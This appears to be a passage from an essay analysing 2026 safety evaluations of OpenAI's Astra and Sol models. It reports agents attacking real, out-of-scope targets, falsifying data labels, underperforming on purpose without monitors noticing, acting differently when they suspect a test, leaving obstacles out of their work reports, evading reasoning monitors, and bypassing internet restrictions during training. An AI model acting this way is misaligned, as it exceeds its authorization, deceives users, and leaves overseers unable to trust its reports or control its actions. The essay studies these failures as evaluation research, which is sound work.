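Both results may also depend on what Astra believed about its situation. In AISI's test, other language models wrote the output of every tool. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly pointed out mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had good reason to think that nothing was real, the 29.2% figure would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in the real world. AISI was still studying this when OpenAI published its report.

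Here, suspecting a test might make the model behave worse, since breaking into an imaginary company harms nobody. The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it suspects a test, as o3 did. The model's suspicion would be reassuring only if it could reliably tell an imaginary company from a real one. OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, models from other companies went out of bounds after wrongly stating that parts of their surroundings were simulated. Suppose an agent holds back only when it believes the target is real, and it mistakes 1 real target in 100 for a simulated one. Given 10,000 opportunities to attack real targets, it would attack about 100 times.

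In one of its own evaluations, AISI gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools. It later reported that the agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. According to OpenAI, the instructions had identified the simulated networks the agents were allowed to attack and named several systems as out of bounds. Of the 19 events AISI identified, two involved Sol and the rest involved another company's models. In October, AISI published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack. These events don't tell us how Astra would behave, but they show that models can leave their assigned scope outside simulations too.

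OpenAI checked Astra's written reasoning for signs that it had passed the planted-target test because it recognised the trap. Astra did think about how the test worked, but mostly about whether the problem was impossible on purpose. Sol, unlike Astra, also reasoned about how the trap was built, and it attacked anyway. This is evidence that Astra did not pass by recognising the trap, but it is not decisive, because Astra reveals less in its reasoning than Sol does. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can also underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing, at least when testers push it to do so.

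The simulated coding sessions allow a better check because they began as real work. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. This expressed awareness does not explain why Astra had fewer serious flags than Sol. Astra had 53% fewer across all tasks and about 57% fewer when tasks with expressed awareness were excluded.

Apollo Research was more cautious about its own results. In one of its tests, a model labelled data for an imaginary study of AI welfare and had an incentive to falsify the labels. Astra falsified them in 17 of 10,000 runs, and Sol in 36 of 100. But Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at the second-highest reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the second-highest. Because of this, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the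 low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. OpenAI's report includes this conclusion.

Apollo's caution seems right for tests that a model can easily recognise. It applies less to the coding sessions, but the improvement there was also much smaller than in the planted-target test. OpenAI may have fixed the failures it already knew about and changed the underlying tendency only a little. The large improvement in the simulated workplaces suggests that more changed, but those scenarios were also tests, and OpenAI had trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions in that kind of setting.

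### The models after Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Less than a month earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. Trained restraint can therefore weaken from one version to the next, or more capable models can turn out to need more of it. Without published scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, it is hard to say which happened.

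OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead. According to its system card, quoted at length in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly tests of agentic work. However, it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

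thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, and because more capable models need more restraint. The argument about recognition is persuasive. If a model recognises tests more often and behaves better when it does, an unchanged score can hide worse behaviour elsewhere. For example, suppose a model never misbehaves in tests it recognises. If it recognises 40% of tests and misbehaves in 5% of the rest, its overall rate is 3%. A successor that recognises 60% and misbehaves in 7.5% of the rest also scores 3%. AISI's results suggest that awareness sometimes works the other way, though, so the direction of the error is uncertain.

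Agents that leave obstacles out of their reports are a more immediate problem for users. If a user is told only that the job is finished, they have no reason to ask what the agent did when it met a locked folder, for example, and may miss the chance to restore a lost file.

OpenAI did not rely on trained restraint alone to control its newest models. After an agent in a training run bypassed its internet restrictions in September, the company paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg reports that it resumed training only after cutting off their internet access.
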